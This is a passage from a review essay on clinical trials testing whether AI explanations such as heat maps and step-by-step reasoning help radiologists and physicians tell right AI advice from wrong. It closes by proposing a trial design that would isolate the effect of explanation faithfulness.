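| Correct advice followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong advice overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on films with and without lesions, rose by 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). Since the heat maps did not help the radiologists find more lesions, the whole gain came from the films without lesions. The radiologists must have correctly cleared about 77% of these, up from about 68%, or roughly four fewer false alarms among 43 films. That could spare patients unnecessary scans, and the radiologists took no longer to decide.

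The last row of the table conflicts with the paper's explanation of its results. Senoner and colleagues write that experts with heat maps were more likely to follow accurate predictions and overrule wrong ones. That was true in a parallel experiment with 48 factory workers who inspected circuit boards, where heat maps raised the share of wrong predictions overruled from 86.4% to 96.9%, but among the radiologists that share fell. Hatherley and colleagues, in their philosophical defence of post hoc explanations, quote Senoner and colleagues' sentence as if it applied to clinicians.

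However, the fall is weak evidence of harm. Judging by its reported accuracy, the classifier was wrong on only five of the 50 films, and Senoner and colleagues give no significance test for this comparison. They also did not test whether the heat maps matched the classifier's computation. Two other algorithms produced similar maps, but methods can agree and still be unfaithful.

### Why the results differ

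The two trials conflict less than they seem to. With the standard model, Jabbour and colleagues' heat maps added 1.5 points to the benefit of the advice, in the same direction as Senoner and colleagues' result. The large losses came from models built to make systematic errors, whereas Senoner and colleagues' classifier was right on about 90% of the films.

The tasks also differed in what a clinician could check. A lung lesion appears as a spot on the X-ray, so a radiologist can look at the area the heat map highlights and see whether the spot is a lesion or a rib crossing a blood vessel. Diagnosing the cause of respiratory failure requires the patient's history, examination and laboratory results as well as the X-ray. Pneumonia and heart failure can cloud the same part of a lung, and a heat map over the cloudy area would not show which disease is responsible. Sánchez hypothesizes more generally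 that AI helps most when its output directs attention to a specific finding that a clinician can check easily.

The trials also used different participants and different measures of accuracy, so they cannot show how much each of these differences mattered.

Other experiments suggest that explanations usually add little benefit beyond the AI's advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reviews a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

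### An explanation that only persuades

An explanation can improve accuracy without helping clinicians tell right advice from wrong. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions about X-rays, and clinicians accept 70% of its correct answers and 40% of its incorrect ones. Adding a heat map raises both rates by 10 points.

Let $e$ be the system's error rate. A clinician is right when she accepts a correct answer or rejects an incorrect one, so her accuracy is

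$$0.7(1-e)+0.6e \quad\text{without the heat map, and}\quad 0.8(1-e)+0.5e \quad\text{with it.}$$

The difference is $0.1(1-2e)$.

| System's error rate | Accuracy without heat map | Accuracy with heat map | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 77% | +8 |
| 30% | 67% | 71% | +4 |
| 50% | 65% | 65% | 0 |
| 70% | 63% | 59% | −4 |

The heat map contains no useful information about which answers are wrong, so a label reading "this system is reliable" could have had the same effect. When the system is usually right, the heat map helps because clinicians were rejecting too many correct answers, but it hurts once the system is wrong more than half the time.

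Senoner and colleagues' results look fairly similar. Their heat maps raised acceptance of correct advice by 9.7 points and of wrong advice by 6.9 points, so persuasion alone could account for most of the gain. If those effects stayed the same at every error rate, the heat maps would improve plain accuracy as long as the classifier was wrong on fewer than about 58% of films. The factory workers, however, became better at both following correct predictions and overruling wrong ones.

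The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious. If accepting a wrong answer does $k$ times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, the heat map does more good than harm only when $e<1/(1+k)$. With $k=4$, the limit falls from 50% to 20%.

An experiment that includes only correct advice cannot detect the harm. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has this limitation, which the researchers acknowledge. In the invented example, such an experiment would show a gain of 10 points regardless of the system's real error rate.

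### Trust is not accuracy

Explanations can increase clinicians' trust in a system without improving their decisions. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), a classifier's advice raised clinicians' balanced accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding explanations increased their trust and confidence but did not significantly improve accuracy further (P = 0.34).

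A later experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), did find a gain. The 76 dermatologists averaged a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with advice alone (95% confidence interval 77.0 to 82.6) and 82.7% with explanations (80.3 to 85.0). With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

*From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how much people trust a system from how much it deserves their trust. More trust is an improvement only if clinicians trusted the system too little before. A hospital that surveys its staff about a new highlighting tool will learn whether they like it, much as the radiologists' ratings of MedGemma's heat maps measured plausibility.

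### Advice from generative models

Several trials have tested advice from generative models without varying the explanation. Sánchez describes one in which Goh and colleagues gave some of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 for difficult cases. Physicians with access had a median reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it (adjusted difference 2 points, 95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%. By contrast, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) reports that AI assistance raised diagnostic accuracy by 12.3 points (2.7 to 22.6).

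Wrong advice from a language model can mislead even trained users. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received language-model suggestions with planted errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. In real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) found no sign that physicians copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes, but this doesn't show what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

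In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) showed 85 doctors and medical students 80 chest X-rays each, with a suggested finding that was right 70% of the time. The suggestion came with no explanation, a heat map, a generated sentence, or both the heat map and the sentence. A classifier chose the finding, and a language decoder attached to it wrote the sentence, so only the written explanation was generative.

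The written explanations made participants rely too much on the advice, and adding a heat map reduced this effect. Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct. Explanations with many errors lowered accuracy when the advice was right, while correct explanations misled people into agreeing with the advice when it was wrong. For example, a system might wrongly suggest pneumonia but accurately describe a cloudy area in the left lung, which makes the wrong diagnosis more convincing. Kayser and colleagues point out that clinical correctness is different from faithfulness.

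*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial closest to the use of a generative model for diagnosis. The trial randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups, and each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases with CT or MRI images. One group worked alone. The other three received either GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Written reasons like these differ from feature attributions but serve the same purpose for the reader.

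Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw little or no explanation (0.3 to 14.2). The next table shows how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's first choice.

| GPT-4's output | Little or no explanation | Five ranked diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
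|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and explanation both right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Diagnosis and explanation both wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify GPT-4's errors. The bottom row supports this only when the reasoning is compared with the ranked list. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the full reasoning as with little or no explanation. The reasoning did seem to help them accept correct diagnoses, even when the reasoning itself contained mistakes.

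Asking GPT-4 for step-by-step reasoning also changed its answers, so the groups received different advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases with that prompt and 75% with the standard one. The step-by-step format still did better in a statistical model that adjusted for this. But when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where GPT-4's correctness was the same in every group, the radiologists' accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with little or no explanation, and the reasoning had no significant effect. They suggest that this restriction removed the cases where AI support mattered most. The radiologists rated the three kinds of advice as about equally helpful.

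### The missing comparison

None of these trials shows whether a faithful explanation leads to better decisions than an unfaithful one. To isolate the effect of faithfulness, researchers would have to give three groups of clinicians the same advice, one group with a faithful explanation, one with an unfaithful explanation and one with no explanation. The two explanations would need to look equally plausible, and some of the advice would have to be wrong. The researchers would then report separately how often each group accepted right and wrong advice.

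For a drafted discharge summary, researchers could keep the draft fixed and use leave-one-out scores to choose which passages to highlight. The faithful highlight would mark the passage with the highest score, and the unfaithful one would mark a passage on the same subject with a score near zero.

No published trial appears to have done this with generative advice, or to have compared source links with attribution highlights. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* comes close, but with a predictive model that recommends insulin doses. In ten cases, the researchers made faulty explanations by shuffling the features and their contribution scores, without telling the clinicians. But experts checked that none of these explanations matched a plausible clinical situation, so clinicians could have rejected them simply because they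 made no sense. The main outcome also combined the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence.

An unfaithful highlight could be more useful than a faithful one. In the earlier example, the model copies an outdated warfarin dose from the admission list. A faithful highlight would mark that list and seem to confirm the mistake, while an unfaithful highlight on the pharmacist's later note would reveal it. Researchers running the trial would therefore also have to record whether each highlighted passage supports or contradicts the draft, or they could mistake the effect of the passage's content for the effect of faithfulness.

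Such a trial would have to be large. If clinicians accepted 50% of wrong statements with unfaithful highlights and 45% with faithful ones, each group would need about 1,560 decisions on wrong statements to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if every decision were independent. If one statement in ten were wrong, each group would have to review about 15,600 statements. The researchers could make the trial smaller by planting more errors, but clinicians who keep finding mistakes may check more carefully than they would in practice.
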